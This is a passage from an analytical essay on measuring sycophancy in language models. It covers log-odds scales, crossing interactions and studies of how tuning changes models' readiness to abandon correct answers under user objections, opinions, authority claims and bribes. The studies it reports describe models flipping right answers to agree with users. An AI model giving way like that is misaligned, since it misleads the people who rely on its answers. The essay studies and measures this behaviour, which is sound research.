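The most serious objection to ranking models by push is that their pushes may not be in the same unit. Doubling every logit in a model leaves its most probable answer to every question the same, with or without pressure. A firmness of 3 and a push of 2 become a firmness of 6 and a push of 4, and the model keeps its answer in both cases. But it now looks twice as susceptible when judged by the size of the push.

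Most models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random their answers are by dividing every logit before the conversion to probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every logit, so an evaluator who estimated log-odds from sampled answers would measure twice as large a shift in the same model under the same pressure.

Training can have a similar effect. Developers train instruction-tuned models to follow requests, and in De Marez and colleagues' data, the firmness of these models varied 3.9 times as widely across questions as that of base models. In raw log-odds, the tuned models looked more susceptible by a median of 2.67. When De Marez and colleagues divided each push by the standard deviation of that model's firmness, the tuned models looked less susceptible by 0.15 standard deviations, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

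They add that raw log-odds remain the relevant scale for protection against flips, because flips occur on that scale. This is a good reason to measure a model's firmness and push in the same unit. But if push exceeds firmness in one unit, it does in any other, so the argument doesn't show that one model's push is comparable with another's.

Dividing by the spread of firmness has its own weakness, because the spread depends on the questions. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions will usually have a larger spread than one with questions of similar difficulty, so every push looks smaller. The spread may also reflect what the model knows. A model that is certain of many facts and unsure of others will have a wide spread, and dividing by it removes some of the difference between that model and one that is vaguely confident about everything.

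Kelkar and colleagues avoid the problem by expressing each effect as a share of another effect in the same model. They compared steering toward critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, with steering that targeted sycophancy directly. Steering toward the roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as targeted steering did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Doubling every logit would leave both percentages unchanged. An evaluator could similarly divide the shift caused by an expert's opinion by the shift caused by a plain objection. This would show which kinds of pressure work relatively well on each model, but not which model is more susceptible to the plain objection.

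Followers of Rasch have raised a related objection to item response theory. Rasch's version gives every question the same discrimination, so a step in ability changes the log-odds by the same amount on every question. *How Interaction Denies Objectivity* argues that letting discrimination vary builds interactions into the measurement and removes any objective basis for comparing people. In its example, boys score 40 with one book and 20 with another, while girls score 20 and 40, so there is no general answer to which group gains more. With language models, sharpness can differ between the models as well as between the questions. If it does, a ranking by raw push depends partly on sharpness, and an evaluator should check whether the ranking stays the same when each model's push is divided by its spread.

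### Models that don't reveal their logits

Researchers can read logits directly only from models they run themselves. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* covers 19 open models that its researchers ran locally for this reason. Companies reveal less about closed models. OpenAI's API, for example, gives log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens (words or parts of words) at each position, according to Sneiderman (2026) in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*. If the suggested answer isn't among them, an evaluator learns only that its probability is below that of the twentieth.

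The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model is right k times out of n, its estimated log-odds are the logarithm of k/(n − k). This is undefined when the model is always right or always wrong. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of right and wrong answers, but this creates a ceiling on the estimate of about 3.7 with 20 samples and 5.3 with 100.

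Model A from the opening example, with a firmness of 4, would give 20 right answers out of 20 about 70% of the time. In those cases the evaluator couldn't distinguish it from a model with a firmness of 8. Estimating log-odds precisely also takes more samples near the ceiling. At 98.2%, it takes about 280 samples per question to match the precision of 20 samples at 50%.

Changing the scale can't recover the missing information. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) tests this with simulated students whose exam was so easy that about a quarter of them got every question right. Among the top fifth, estimates on a bounded scale and an unbounded one correlated only weakly with true ability, at about 0.28 for both. The two scales produced the same number of distinct estimates, because students with identical answers get identical scores. Harder questions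 would separate the students. For a language model, an evaluator can also take more samples or, where the developer allows it, read the logits.

### Letters and written answers

Even when the logits are available, the probability of a letter may not match what the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first letter with the answer in the full reply. On a broad knowledge test, the two differed in 51% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which often began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. For three Mistral models, they differed in 9% to 15%. These models are old, but Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) later found that even how the space after "Answer:" is handled can change measured accuracy by up to 11% and reorder the ranking of models.

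Many current models also reason at length before they answer. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 500 difficult multiple-choice questions. The model's most probable answer letter was correct 50.4% of the time without reasoning, and its accuracy rose to 76.8% after full reasoning. An evaluator who measured firmness without reasoning would often be measuring the model's preference for an answer it wouldn't give after reasoning.

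The remedy is to read the probabilities of the answer letters after the reasoning ends. Carlon and colleagues found that the most probable letter then matched the written answer in at least 98.3% of cases. But those probabilities depend on the particular reasoning before them. A model may be nearly certain of A after one line of reasoning and nearly certain of B after another, so its firmness on the question depends on how often it reaches each answer. Measuring that takes repeated runs, so the limits of sampling apply again, even for open models.

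### Users see answers

A push that lowers firmness from 8 to 4 reduces the probability of the right answer only from 99.97% to 98.2%, which makes almost no difference to the user. An evaluator could reasonably ask why such a shift should count against a model.

One reason to measure the shift in log-odds is that it may predict what happens under more pressure. Suppose a model has a firmness of 5 and each objection has a push of 2. The probability of the right answer falls from 99.3% to 95.3% after one objection, 73.1% after two and 26.9% after three. A test with a single objection would record a small drop in probability and no flip, but the shift in log-odds would predict the flip two objections later. This prediction depends on whether the pushes from repeated objections add up, which evaluators can check by continuing the conversation.

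## Which differences no change of scale can remove

In the opening example, B shifted more than A in percentage points but not in log-odds. Some comparisons between models, however, come out the same on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

### When two lines cross

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which differences no change of scale can remove in experiments on memory. In a made-up experiment, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls by more points in the second. Psychologists care about recall because it reflects the quality of the stored information, so whether forgetting is faster in the second condition depends on how recall relates to quality. Loftus drew four curves that could connect them. With two of the curves, quality also fell faster in the second condition. With another it fell equally in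 both, and with the last it fell faster in the first.

An interaction is a difference between two changes. It is *removable* if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. To check this, Loftus plots the four scores as two lines, then swaps the factors and plots them again. If the lines cross in either plot, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. For two AI models with and without pressure, the lines cross when the models move in opposite directions, or when the model that starts higher finishes lower.

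| Models | First model | Second model | Do the lines cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini | 72.1% to 18.4% | 65.1% to 61.1% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 89.4% to 83.3% | 78.0% to 76.0% | no |
| H and L | 80% to 70% | 60% to 50% | no |
| A and B | 98.2% to 88.1% | 73.1% to 26.9% | no |

The first two rows use scores from PARROT, the test with a false expert. GPT-4 started higher than GPT-4o-mini and ended lower, so it fell further on any scale. The comparison between A and B depends on the scale, and one that stretched the top even more than log-odds do would make A's fall the larger one. The tie between H and L also depends on the scale, since changing the scale can create an interaction as easily as remove one.

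We can settle some of these cases if we know roughly how the scale bends. If equal steps in preference add less and less probability towards the top, then a model that scores higher and loses at least as many points must have moved further in preference. Loftus notes that S-shaped curves don't generally allow this inference, because they bend both ways. But the log-odds curve bends only one way above 50%, and all the scores in the middle two rows are at or above that level. So on log-odds, or any other scale with that shape, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved further than GPT-4.1, and H moved further than L.

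Some interactions are permanent even though their lines don't cross. Loftus gives a test for them, *double cancellation*, which needs at least three levels of each factor. The figures below are Loftus's, relabelled as the share of answers that each of three models changes under each of three kinds of pressure.

| Model | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 70% | 90% |
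| Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| P | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The models rank in the same order under every pressure, and the pressures rank in the same order for every model. Suppose that on some scale each score were the sum of one number for the model and one for the pressure. R under pressure 2 scores higher than Q under pressure 3 (70% against 65%), and Q under pressure 1 scores higher than P under pressure 2 (45% against 35%). Adding these inequalities and cancelling the terms on both sides implies that R under pressure 1 scores higher than P under pressure 3. But R scores 50% under pressure 1 and P scores 55% under pressure 3, so no such scale exists. If P had changed only 40% of its answers under pressure 3, a change of scale could have removed the interaction. The conclusion depends on gaps as small as 5 points, so an evaluator would need to ask many questions before relying on it.

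These tests assume that a higher preference always gives a higher score, which fails at exactly 0% or 100%. They also don't account for averaging across questions. Suppose model F has log-odds of 1 in favour of the right answer on every question, while model G is practically certain of every answer but wrong on 35% of them. An objection that lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2 takes F from 73% to 27% and leaves G at 65%. The lines cross even though both models' log-odds moved equally. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, a change in the scale of their accuracy scores can't explain the crossing, but a difference in how firmly they held their answers still could.

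### How often researchers find a crossing

Published crossings are rare. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, reviewed all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Only four crossed. Another 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline, meaning the lines touched because one factor seemed to have no effect in one condition.

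In theory, no change of scale can remove borderline cases, but they depend on two scores being exactly equal, which a non-significant test doesn't prove. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that such a case can arise simply because a condition is too easy or too hard, since small differences are difficult to detect near a ceiling or floor. An AI model that scores 99.5% and "doesn't react" to an objection is a likely example.

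Few psychologists seem to know the distinction between interactions that a change of scale can remove and those it cannot. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed invented results to 100 students and faculty members, and only four recognised the removable interaction as removable. None of the 14 introductory textbooks they checked mentioned the problem. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales among the situations where the problem arises, and sycophancy tests usually involve both.

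Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct scale for researchers to find and use. In one successful theory of quick decisions, evidence builds up at a certain rate until a person responds, so that rate looks like a better measure than response time. But the rate may itself depend non-linearly on the firing of neurons, and an interaction that vanishes at one level can return at the next. The same is true of logits, which are the output of many layers of computation. If pushes turn out to add up in log-odds, an evaluator should report this as a fact about log-odds.

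Wagenmakers and colleagues accept interactions as descriptions of the observed scores. For claims about the underlying process, they recommend either trying several plausible scales or *matching*, which means adjusting the task until both groups start at the same score. Models A and C show why matching works. Both start at 98.2%, and C finishes lower, so C fell further on every scale.

### The same problem in economics

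Economists often estimate a policy's effect by taking the change in places that adopted it and subtracting the change in places that didn't. This method, *difference-in-differences*, relies on the *parallel trends* assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Comparing two AI models by raw change requires a similar assumption, that equally susceptible models would change by the same number of points.

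Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved when parallel trends can hold on every order-preserving scale at once. The share of each group below any given value has to change by the same amount in both groups. In practice, this leaves three possibilities:

- The groups have the same distribution of outcomes in each period, as if someone had formed them at random.
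- Neither group's distribution changes over time.
- Each group is a mixture, in the same proportions, of people who might as well have been assigned at random and people whose outcomes stay stable.

In their example of a mixture, half the workers are young and half are older. The young workers' wages rise in the same way in both groups, while the older workers' wages are stable. In both groups, the average wage rises by 10.47 and the average logarithm of wages rises by 0.50. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, describes such conditions as unlikely in most of the settings where economists use it. They seem no more likely for two AI models with different baselines.

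Data can sometimes show that the conditions fail. Suppose H gives the right answer a probability above 99% on 30% of questions, and an objection cuts that share to 10%. To match H on every scale, L would also have to lose 20 percentage points from that band, which is impossible if it started with only 5% of its questions there. Roth and Sant'Anna ran this kind of check on American wages. For 2007 to 2015, parallel trends on every scale would have required a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. For 2010 to 2015, they found no clear contradiction, which doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

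For outcomes with only two values, such as right and wrong, parallel trends on one scale imply parallel trends on all of them. This theorem doesn't settle the choice between percentages and log-odds, because it only covers rescaling the outcome itself, which just relabels the two values, for example by scoring a right answer 10 instead of 1. Log-odds rescale a model's average accuracy.

Athey and Imbens (2002), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models*, replace parallel trends with an assumption that doesn't depend on the scale. In their *changes-in-changes* model, a person's outcome depends only on the period and an unobserved characteristic, such as ability, whichever group they are in. More ability always means a better outcome. The groups may differ in ability, but each group's distribution of ability must stay the same over time.

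The method then needs only ranks. Suppose L's right-answer probabilities on four questions are 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% at baseline, and 20%, 40%, 70% and 92% after an objection. H starts at 70%, 90%, 98% and 98%. L fell from 70% to 40%, so the prediction for H's 70% is also 40%. The full prediction is 40%, 70%, 92% and 92%, and working in log-odds gives the same four values when converted back to probabilities. If H finishes at 60%, 80%, 95% and 95%, it is steadier than predicted on every scale.

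This amounts to baseline adjustment with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. It has the same weakness, since questions with the same baseline score may be harder for one model than for the other. It also gives no estimate for a baseline of 99.5% if L never reaches that level. For yes-or-no outcomes, Athey and Imbens need a further strong assumption to get a single estimate, and without it they can only give a range.

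### An opinion and a dispute with the same control

The best evidence of a crossing between language models comes from SycoLens, a procedure Huang and Zhang published in October 2026. They compared each conversation with and without the user's line, using about 760,000 replays of moral stories and arithmetic problems across eleven models.

Two of the lines are a stated opinion, where the user is "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, and a bare dispute, where the user says "I don't think your answer is right." The table shows how many percentage points each line added to the rate of changed verdicts on the moral stories.

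| Model | Stated opinion | Bare dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |

Both figures for a model come from subtracting the same control rate, so it cancels out when we compare them. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict more often after the opinion than after the dispute, and Haiku did the reverse. Both statements remain true on any order-preserving scale, even if each model has a different one.

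Unequal baselines can't explain this pattern either. If the opinion were the stronger pressure for every model on every story, each model would change its verdict at least as often after the opinion as after the dispute, however firm it was at the start and however its preferences turned into answers. This would still hold after averaging over stories, so the problem with models F and G doesn't arise. But Haiku changed its verdict more often after the dispute and GPT-5-mini more often after the opinion, so no single ranking of the two pressures fits both models.

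The opinion might be stronger on some stories and the dispute on others, in the same way for both models. If GPT-5-mini were undecided on the first kind of story and Haiku on the second, their averages could still cross without any difference in disposition. Huang and Zhang did find that different models are undecided on largely different stories. The explanation still seems unlikely for gaps of 33 points in one direction and 9 in the other, but comparing the two lines story by story would test it.

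The crossing also makes an overall ranking of the two models unreliable. Averaged over both lines, GPT-5-mini moved by 21.4 points and Haiku by 17.4. Averaging the logarithms of the effects instead reverses the order, with a typical effect of 13.4 for GPT-5-mini and 16.9 for Haiku. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable. Here the smallest effect is the overall difference between the models, the figure a leaderboard would report.

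The same pattern appears across the ten models in Huang and Zhang's main comparison. The models' rankings under opinions of different strengths had an average correlation of 0.82, and their rankings under different civil disputes averaged 0.88. The average correlation between rankings under an opinion and rankings under a dispute was −0.01.

Even the user's confidence has no consistent effect. These figures come from the stories on which Huang and Zhang tried all three levels:

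| Model | User hesitant | User fairly confident | User certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +18.5 | +25.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | +25.2 | +39.8 | +21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +35.6 | +14.4 | +10.8 |

Sonnet 5 gave way more often as the user became more confident, while Haiku gave way less often. An evaluator who tested only hesitant users would rank Haiku as the most easily moved of the three models, and one who tested only confident users would rank it as the steadiest.

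### Divided verdicts and settled ones

A change of scale can remove the largest difference Huang and Zhang found, which is between divided stories and settled ones, where all 21 baseline verdicts agreed. The opinion moved verdicts about 40 points more on divided stories than on settled ones, and the dispute moved them 36.5 points more on divided stories. The pattern was clear in nine of the ten models, and the tenth, Claude Opus 5, hardly moved on any story.

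Verdicts changed in the same direction on both kinds of story but by different amounts. On settled stories, the rate at which verdicts change starts near zero, where the size of a shift in log-odds depends heavily on the starting rate. A rise of 17.5 points, Sonnet 5's average on its settled stories, is a shift of 2.5 in log-odds from a starting rate of 2% and 5.4 from a starting rate of 0.1%. Telling those two starting rates apart would take hundreds of replays of a single story. The 40-point difference therefore doesn't show that models are more open to persuasion when undecided.

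A model's overall effect depends on its mix of settled and divided stories. Suppose two models both move by 15 points on settled stories and 55 on divided ones. If 10% of the stories are divided for one model and 40% for the other, their overall effects are 19 and 31 points. Huang and Zhang therefore recommend reporting the effect and the number of stories at each distance from the model's boundary.

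Settled stories, those on which all 21 baseline verdicts agreed, still account for much of the total effect because there are so many of them. For the three models that the opinion moved most, they accounted for between 53% and 61% of it. In one of these stories, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then called it wrong after the user claimed to be fairly confident that it was wrong. A test made up only of dilemmas would miss such cases.

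### Opposite shifts on the same 36 questions

Gupta and colleagues found a weaker crossing when they audited SycEval. Benchmarks usually tell the model to reply in a fixed form, such as a single letter, so that grading can be automatic. They moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question and compared two small models on the 36 multiple-choice questions that both had answered correctly. After the move, the rate of giving up right answers rose by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B.

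Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 7.8% to zero and could fall no further, so the size of its shift means little. But a floor effect can't reverse the direction of a shift. If the two models moved in opposite directions, no change of scale can remove that difference.

The signs are less certain. The fall of 7.8 points isn't statistically significant by itself (p = 0.10). The difference between the two shifts is significant (p = 0.0059), and remains so after correcting for Gupta and colleagues' six main tests, but not after correcting for all 41 of their comparisons. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between its two positions.

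Gupta and colleagues also moved SycEval's exact instruction on the free-form questions, where Qwen3-4B's rate (35.6% without any format instruction) was well above the floor. Qwen3-4B's rate changed by 0.7 points, and a further test ruled out a change of more than 4.5 points in either direction. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell by 5.1 points. The interaction is borderline, with only one model's rate shifting, and Qwen2.5-3B was not included, so the opposite shifts have not been replicated.

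The audit contains a more convincing crossing, which concerns when the user objects. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made after. Gupta and colleagues had both versions name an alternative answer, then measured how often each model ended up giving the user's answer.

| Model | User's claim | Objection after the answer | Objection before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
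| Llama-3.1-8B | wrong | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | right | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | wrong | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | right | 42.4% | 79.9% |

Llama followed the user less often when the objection came first, and Qwen3-4B followed the user more often, whether the user was right or wrong. A second run of Qwen3-4B gave almost the same overall difference. But the models answered different sets of questions, which may have contributed to the contrast between them. On free-form questions, Llama's shift was again clearly negative, but Qwen3-4B's rise of 5.7 points was not significant.

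### Why the models differ, and whether the wording matters

A crossing shows that two models respond differently, but not why. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation under pressure, while Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any work. Under four of the six civil lines, the share of Sonnet's replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. After a stated opinion, Sonnet gave up wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones, while Haiku gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A flip rate would count Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's mistakes the same way.

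The moral stories don't allow such a check, because Huang and Zhang don't treat any verdict as the true one. Comparing the two lines also can't show which feature GPT-5-mini responds to, because the opinion names a verdict and expresses some confidence, while the dispute does neither.

A crossing found with one wording has to be tested with others before it can be generalized. Huang and Zhang paraphrased every line and tried the new versions on 80 new stories. Correlations within each family of lines again exceeded those between families, with a gap of 0.65 compared with 0.86 in the main study, so the general split between opinions and disputes is not just an accident of phrasing. Individual figures depend more on wording, especially for disputes. On identical stories, two wordings of the same mild dispute had effects on Sonnet 5 that differed by 20.2 points, whereas the effects of two wordings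 of the opinion differed by at most 1 point for eight of the ten models.

The correlation between the models' rankings under opinions and under disputes also depends on the form of the reply. It was about zero when the models wrote freely and 0.65 when they had to answer yes or no. Part of that increase may come from a tendency to say "no" under pressure. The correlation was 0.34 when measured using only the phrasing where this tendency can't inflate it.

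A model's reaction also does not carry over from one task to another. The stated opinion moved GPT-5-mini by only about 4 points on arithmetic problems near the model's boundary, compared with 65 on divided moral stories. The same opinion moved Haiku by 13 points on the moral stories overall and by about 70 on the arithmetic.

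## Is a steady model firm or hard to push

Two models can have the same low flip rate, one because it held its answers firmly and the other because it hardly moved. Evaluators disagree about whether such models are equally steady.

Firmness is part of what makes a model steady if the goal is to count failures, since a model that keeps a right answer because it was sure of it has still kept it. But an evaluator who wants to know how training changed a model's susceptibility to pressure needs to compare flip rates on answers held with equal firmness, because training that only made the model surer of its answers would also lower the overall flip rate. In Pearl's terms, the change in the overall flip rate is the total effect of training, and the comparison at equal firmness is meant to estimate the direct effect.

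These effects can work in opposite directions. Models D and E, from the discussion of log-odds, answer the same number of questions correctly, but E holds most of its answers more firmly. Suppose training turned D into E and also raised the push of an objection from 2 to 3.

| | Flip rate at a push of 2 | Flip rate at a push of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| D's firmness | 40% | 60% |
| E's firmness | 10% | 20% |

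The flip rate falls from 40% to 20% even though the model has become more susceptible. When we measure in percentage points, the effect we attribute to firmness also depends on which factor we change first. If we change firmness first, it lowers the rate by 30 points and the larger push raises it by 10. If we change the push first, it raises the rate by 20 points and firmness lowers it by 40. In log-odds the order makes no difference, because the preference under pressure is firmness minus push.

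### The same questions before and after tuning

De Marez and colleagues used this subtraction to study instruction tuning. For a given question, wrong answer and kind of pressure, they split the difference between a tuned model and its base:

difference in preference under pressure = difference in firmness + sensitivity term

The sensitivity term is the base model's push minus the tuned model's, so a negative value means the tuned model moved further. Suppose a base model has a firmness of 3 and a push of 4, so it ends at −1 and flips. Its tuned version has a firmness of 12 and a push of 6, so it ends at 6. The difference of 7 between their final values consists of 9 from firmness and −2 from sensitivity.

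The comparison includes only questions on which both models preferred the truth before any pressure. This means both models are scored on the same questions, but the result doesn't cover questions that only one of them initially got right.

The 56 open models came from six families and had between 0.3 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the right answer and one plausible wrong answer, shown in both orders. De Marez and colleagues dropped questions that a model never answered correctly in 20 free-form attempts, so a flip usually meant giving up an answer the model could produce on its own.

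Eight of the 13 manipulations endorsed the wrong answer. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers on average, a random person's 46%, a bribe 33% and a majority's opinion 21%. When users stated the wrong answer as their own belief, the rate rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. The other five manipulations added social context without favouring an answer, such as the user claiming to be a professor, and each flipped fewer than 1% of answers. A user's status alone therefore had almost no effect on these questions.

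### More firmness, about the same push

De Marez and colleagues matched 23 tuned models with base models of the same family and size to isolate the effect of tuning. On shared items, the flip rate was 23.3% for the base models and 16.3% for the tuned ones. The table gives the median of each part of the difference, first in log-odds and then in units of each model's spread (the standard deviation of its firmness across items).

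| Part of the difference | Log-odds | Own spread |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | +10.75 | +1.10 |
| Sensitivity term | −2.67 | +0.15 |

Measured in log-odds, tuning made models far firmer and somewhat easier to push. A gain of 10.75 log-odds multiplies the odds of the right answer by more than 40,000. Measured in units of spread, the gain in firmness is still large, but the sensitivity term changes sign. Its 95% interval runs from −0.19 to +0.49, so the data don't show that tuning made models either easier or harder to push.

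The sign changes because tuned models have 3.9 times the spread of base models. In a made-up example, a base model with a spread of 2 that moves 1.3 in log-odds has moved 0.65 of its spread. A tuned model with a spread of 7.8 that moves 4 has moved 0.51 of its spread. The tuned model moved 2.7 further in log-odds but less far relative to its spread.

Dividing by the spread treats one standard deviation as the same amount of preference in every model. This would be exactly right if tuning had only multiplied every logit by 3.9. Firmness in units of spread would then have stayed the same, but it rose by 1.10, so tuning did more than scale the logits. If part of the wider spread reflects the tuned models' knowledge, the true sensitivity term is less favourable than +0.15.

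The two columns support the same conclusion about protection against flips, which De Marez and colleagues still describe in raw log-odds. Tuned models flipped less because they gained much more firmness than they lost through larger pushes. The columns differ only on whether tuning changed susceptibility.

In another check, they sorted items into quarters by the average firmness of the base and tuned models. The tuned model flipped less in every quarter, by 3.7 to 9.6 points. This doesn't compare the models at equal firmness, because they averaged over the pair, so the tuned model could still be much firmer than its base within each quarter.

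The benefit also depended on the kind of pressure, even though the gain in firmness was 10.75 in every case, since it was measured before any pressure was applied.

| Pressure | Change in flip rate | Sensitivity term, log-odds | Sensitivity term, own spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's belief | −9.1 points | −1.75 | +0.34 |
| Authority | −6.3 points | −3.98 | −0.08 |
| Bribe | −0.7 points | −3.25 | +0.03 |

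Under bribes, the median preference for the truth is a poor guide to how many answers flip. On the median item, the tuned model's preference for the truth after a bribe was 7.19 higher than the base model's. But flips happen on items near the boundary, where tuning prevented 327 flips and caused 301. A benchmark that used only bribes would therefore show no benefit from tuning, despite the clear benefit when the pressure comes from users' beliefs.

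These results come from 28,704 paired comparisons but only 87 distinct questions. Each pair of models shared an average of 156 combinations of a question and a wrong answer. Resampling the questions gives an interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for the overall fall in flips. The fall is unreliable when the 23 pairs of models are the sample, because its direction varies with size.

### Small models, and gains that flip rates hide

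In 17 of the 23 pairs, the tuned model had the lower flip rate under its most damaging manipulation. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among models with at most 2 billion parameters, the sensitivity term was −0.91 in units of spread, so tuning seems to have made the smallest models easier to push. The overall figure of +0.15 averages these models with the larger ones.

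De Marez and colleagues used the same split to compare the smallest and largest models in each family. The figures are again medians in log-odds, so the columns don't add up exactly.

| Change from smallest to largest | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Sensitivity term | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Preference for the truth under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

The flip rate fell with size only among tuned models, but the larger base model still seems steadier than the smaller one. It had the stronger preference for the truth under pressure in 81.0% of the paired observations. Of the answers that only one of the two base models kept, the larger kept 716 and the smaller kept 129.

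Those counts mean the flip rate did improve on shared items. The flat relation came from an analysis that ranked items separately within each model, so the firmest quarter of a small model's items could be quite different from the firmest quarter of a large model's. A flip rate can't measure all of the gain, because a preference can grow without an answer crossing the threshold. But part of the gain probably disappeared because the analysis compared the models on different questions.

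De Marez and colleagues also simulated base and tuned models that had the same average firmness and the same average push at each size. This removed about 80% of the statistical interaction between size and tuning (95% interval 55% to 92%), so these two quantities explain most of the reversal in small models.

### The same sentence at equal firmness

Yao and colleagues hold firmness equal more directly. They tested 13 saved versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These came from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it, and some lineages include intermediate stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse replies.

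The models answered four sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence that named one option. For each model, Yao and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly, ranked them by firmness and split them into fifths. They then plotted push and flip rate against the median firmness of each fifth. Where two models' lines cover the same firmness, the vertical distance between them is the difference in push or flip rate at equal firmness.

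Training after the base stage multiplied a typical answer's lead over its nearest rival by 2 to 20. Accuracy changed by a few points on three of the four sets and by up to 17 on the fourth. When the user wrote "I think the answer is B", the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between a model's loosest and firmest fifths, while firmness increased several times over. The flip rate therefore depended mostly on firmness. When the claim came with the question, trained models flipped less than their base models even though the claim pushed them no less.

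Every base model already deferred to such claims. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's claim pushes a model more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the same sentence had the larger effect in a base model and its released descendant. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study because it compares pushes only within a model, so differences in sharpness between models can't affect it.

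A user who insisted had a larger push than a professor, so the order was not simply one of credibility. The base models' deference was also weak. A sentence that mentioned option B without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's claim. In base models, the professor's claim and the user's opinion each added only about 1 in log-odds beyond the effect of the mention. They added between 2 and 4 in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed close to the base level in the models descended from Llama-3.1.

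So the order came from pretraining, and later training made the pushes larger in some lineages. That fits the negative sensitivity term that De Marez and colleagues found in raw log-odds. It doesn't solve the problem of units, because the trained models are also sharper.

### When the user objects after the answer

The results change when the model has already answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with an objection that gave no reason and no alternative. They grouped the answers into fifths by how firmly the model held them. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, giving up 20% or fewer in nearly every fifth and almost none in the firmest. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. They gave up more answers than their base models at every level of firmness, though Mistral's released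 model was close to its base model in the firmest fifth.

Greater firmness can't explain this pattern, because it would make trained models give up fewer answers. Something in later training made them more responsive to objections. Yao and colleagues call giving up an answer after an objection "capitulation", to distinguish it from deferring to a claim presented with the question.

An objection that named an alternative had a much larger effect. As part of the original question, "I think the answer is B" flipped between 12% and 52% of the trained models' right answers. As a reply to their answer, the same sentence flipped between 61% and 100%. For several models, firmness offered almost no protection:

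| Model | Share of firmest fifth that flipped |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, every trained stage | all |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct | nearly all |
| Tülu-3, three stages | a third to three quarters |
| Llama-3.1 base | about half |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | about a quarter |
| Mistral base | none |

Under a bare objection, every trained model gave up fewer of its firm answers than of its loose ones, and Qwen2.5 Instruct did so even when the user named an alternative. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that trained models give up answers at a rate unrelated to how firmly they hold them is therefore too strong. Later training also does not explain every case, because the Llama-3.1 base model flipped about half of its answers at every level of firmness. Tülu-3, which developers built from that base, did not clearly do worse on its firmest answers.

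This comparison has limitations too. The bare objection names no option, so it can only be used to measure the share of answers given up, not a push toward a particular option. Where OLMo-2 flips 100% of answers, the rate is at its ceiling and can't be used to tell which training stage is most susceptible. Yao and colleagues also measured firmness before the model had written an answer, although a model may hold an answer more firmly once that answer is in the conversation. Unlike Huang and Zhang, they didn't subtract the answers that would have changed anyway. None of this seems likely to explain a difference as large as the one between Mistral's base model, which flipped on none of its firmest answers, and its released version, which flipped on nearly all of them.

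### Four base models with conflicting results

A third study found that most tuned models flipped more often than their base models, whereas the other two found that tuned models flipped less often. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their tuned versions seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier answer. The Llama-3.1-8B base model flipped 11 times, and its tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other base models flipped at most 3.9% as often as their tuned versions. Only the Qwen2.5-7B base model flipped more often than its tuned version.

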